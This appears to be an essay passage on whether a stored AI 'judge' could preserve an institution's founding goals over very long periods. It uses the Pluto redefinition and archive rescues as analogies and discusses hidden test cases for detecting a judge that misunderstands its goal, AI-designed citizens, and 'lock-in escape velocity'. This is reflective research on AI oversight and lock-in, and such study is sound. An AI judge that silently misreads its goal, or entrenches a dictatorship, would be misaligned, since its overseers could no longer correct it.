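Finnveden and colleagues note that a short summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. For example, a judge from 2000 would probably be alarmed to read that "the institution has stopped protecting one of the planets", even if the summary were accurate. They therefore want either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar for objections. If the bar were low, the less-informed copies would reject much of what the other copy had reasonably learned, though a high bar would let subtle misreadings through.

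The check is more useful against gross errors. The less-informed copies would surely object if the judge ruled that the best way to protect the planets was to dismantle them and store the material. Catching gross errors may be enough for some goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system for preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction doesn't need to treat every borderline case as its creators would, as long as it stops the obvious cases.

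### Stopping change in the world

If learning causes the trouble, an institution could ban research into philosophical questions that might unsettle its values. Finnveden and colleagues note that even incoherent values could last if nobody was allowed to examine them. A more extreme institution could also halt technological and all other social change, so that the judge never had to handle an unfamiliar case. This option is the main reason Finnveden and colleagues are confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth.

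A ban on further searching would have worked for Pluto. If astronomers had stopped searching in 2000, they would not have discovered Eris and would have had less reason to redefine "planet". But the ban would also have prevented them from discovering that they had been wrong about something important. Similarly, an institution under such a ban could never correct any misreading it began with.

An institution cannot stop all change. Over millions of years, rivers change course and species evolve, so a goal that mentions a river border or a particular animal would still need interpreting. Halting technology too early could also leave the institution unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

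In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Dai doubted that a civilisation could ban philosophy and keep developing technology, since new technologies raise philosophical questions, including how to use them safely. When he asked how anyone could filter out all dangerous reasoning, Finnveden answered that they could be "unreasonably conservative" and let no AI system work on anything that resembled ethics, though he added that this seemed like a bad idea. Riedel stressed that the paper's argument was mostly about technological feasibility, which is a fair defence of the paper but doesn't justify using the method. Dai replied that feasibility may be the wrong test, because if the only workable method of preserving a goal destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than whether the method worked.

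### How the judge compares with an archive

A stored judge would have solved a problem that delayed several rescues of old data. In 2000 Patricia Straat could explain what the Viking time stamps meant, but only because she was still alive and someone thought to ask her. A judge could answer such questions indefinitely. Readers can use a printed description of a simple computer to run a program, but not to find out what the results are for.

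Regular use would help too. Hardly anybody used the BBC Domesday system, so few people noticed as the players disappeared. By contrast, people would notice immediately if browsers stopped displaying HTML. Similarly, an institution that consults its judge every week would soon find out if the judge stopped running. Regular use offers much less protection against a judge that runs well but misunderstands the goal.

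In the archive cases, people usually caught silent errors by comparing the result with something independent. Yuheng Luo had his colleagues' earlier results, Adrian Pearce had a working Domesday machine, and JAXA had two versions of the seismometer data that different universities had processed. The founders of an institution could provide a similar check by recording their rulings on a set of test cases and hiding some of them from the judge. The hidden cases would show whether the judge had learned the goal properly. But they would all come from the founders' time, and the judge's main purpose is to rule on cases the founders could not foresee.

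Once the founders are dead, the best remaining check on the judge would be people who understand the goal independently, but there might not be any. Forethought expects most new minds after AGI to be AI systems whose designers chose their preferences, and suggests that the citizens of a future dictatorship might sincerely support it for that reason. If those citizens were designed to accept the judge's rulings, they would also accept its mistakes.

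### Whether the meaning should stay fixed

Finnveden and colleagues agree that preserving bad values could be a catastrophe, but they also see reasons to make some things permanent, such as basic human rights. They think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all changes except those from sources it has approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The judge would then have much less to interpret, but it would still have to recognise a vote. If most of the population were digital minds that could copy themselves, there would be another ontological crisis, because it would be unclear who counted as one person under the founders' idea of "one person, one vote".

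Forethought worries that the ability to design new minds could end moral progress. If moral views improve mainly because new generations don't simply inherit the opinions of older ones, people who can choose their successors' values may make the prejudices of their own time permanent.

The essay also argues that the method doesn't have to be perfect at the start. A government that can secure its power for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, which Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty such periods would total over ten million years. But every period has to succeed. If each had a 95% chance, the chance that all 20 would succeed would be about 36%.

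Forethought suggests that the American founders may already have achieved something like this, because their liberal values have lasted for more than 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". But the modifications matter a great deal. Madison owned slaves, and Americans later abolished slavery through the amendment procedure that the founders had put in the Constitution. Much of what people now value in the document comes from later amendments and interpretations, some of which Madison's ghost might well have rejected.

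Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, from March 2026, defends a limited kind of early commitment. It argues that some agreements benefit both sides only while the outcome is uncertain, just as people can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. The forum post announcing the paper contrasts this with a widely held view that people should avoid binding decisions until they understand more. Forethought wants safeguards, including proof that the parties understand what they are agreeing to, a cap on how much of their future resources they can stake, and a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made.

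To cancel such a deal, someone would have to establish, possibly long afterwards, what the parties understood when they signed it. A stored mind that had talked to both sides at the time could give useful evidence. It would need far less information about the present than a judge does, because the question is about the past.
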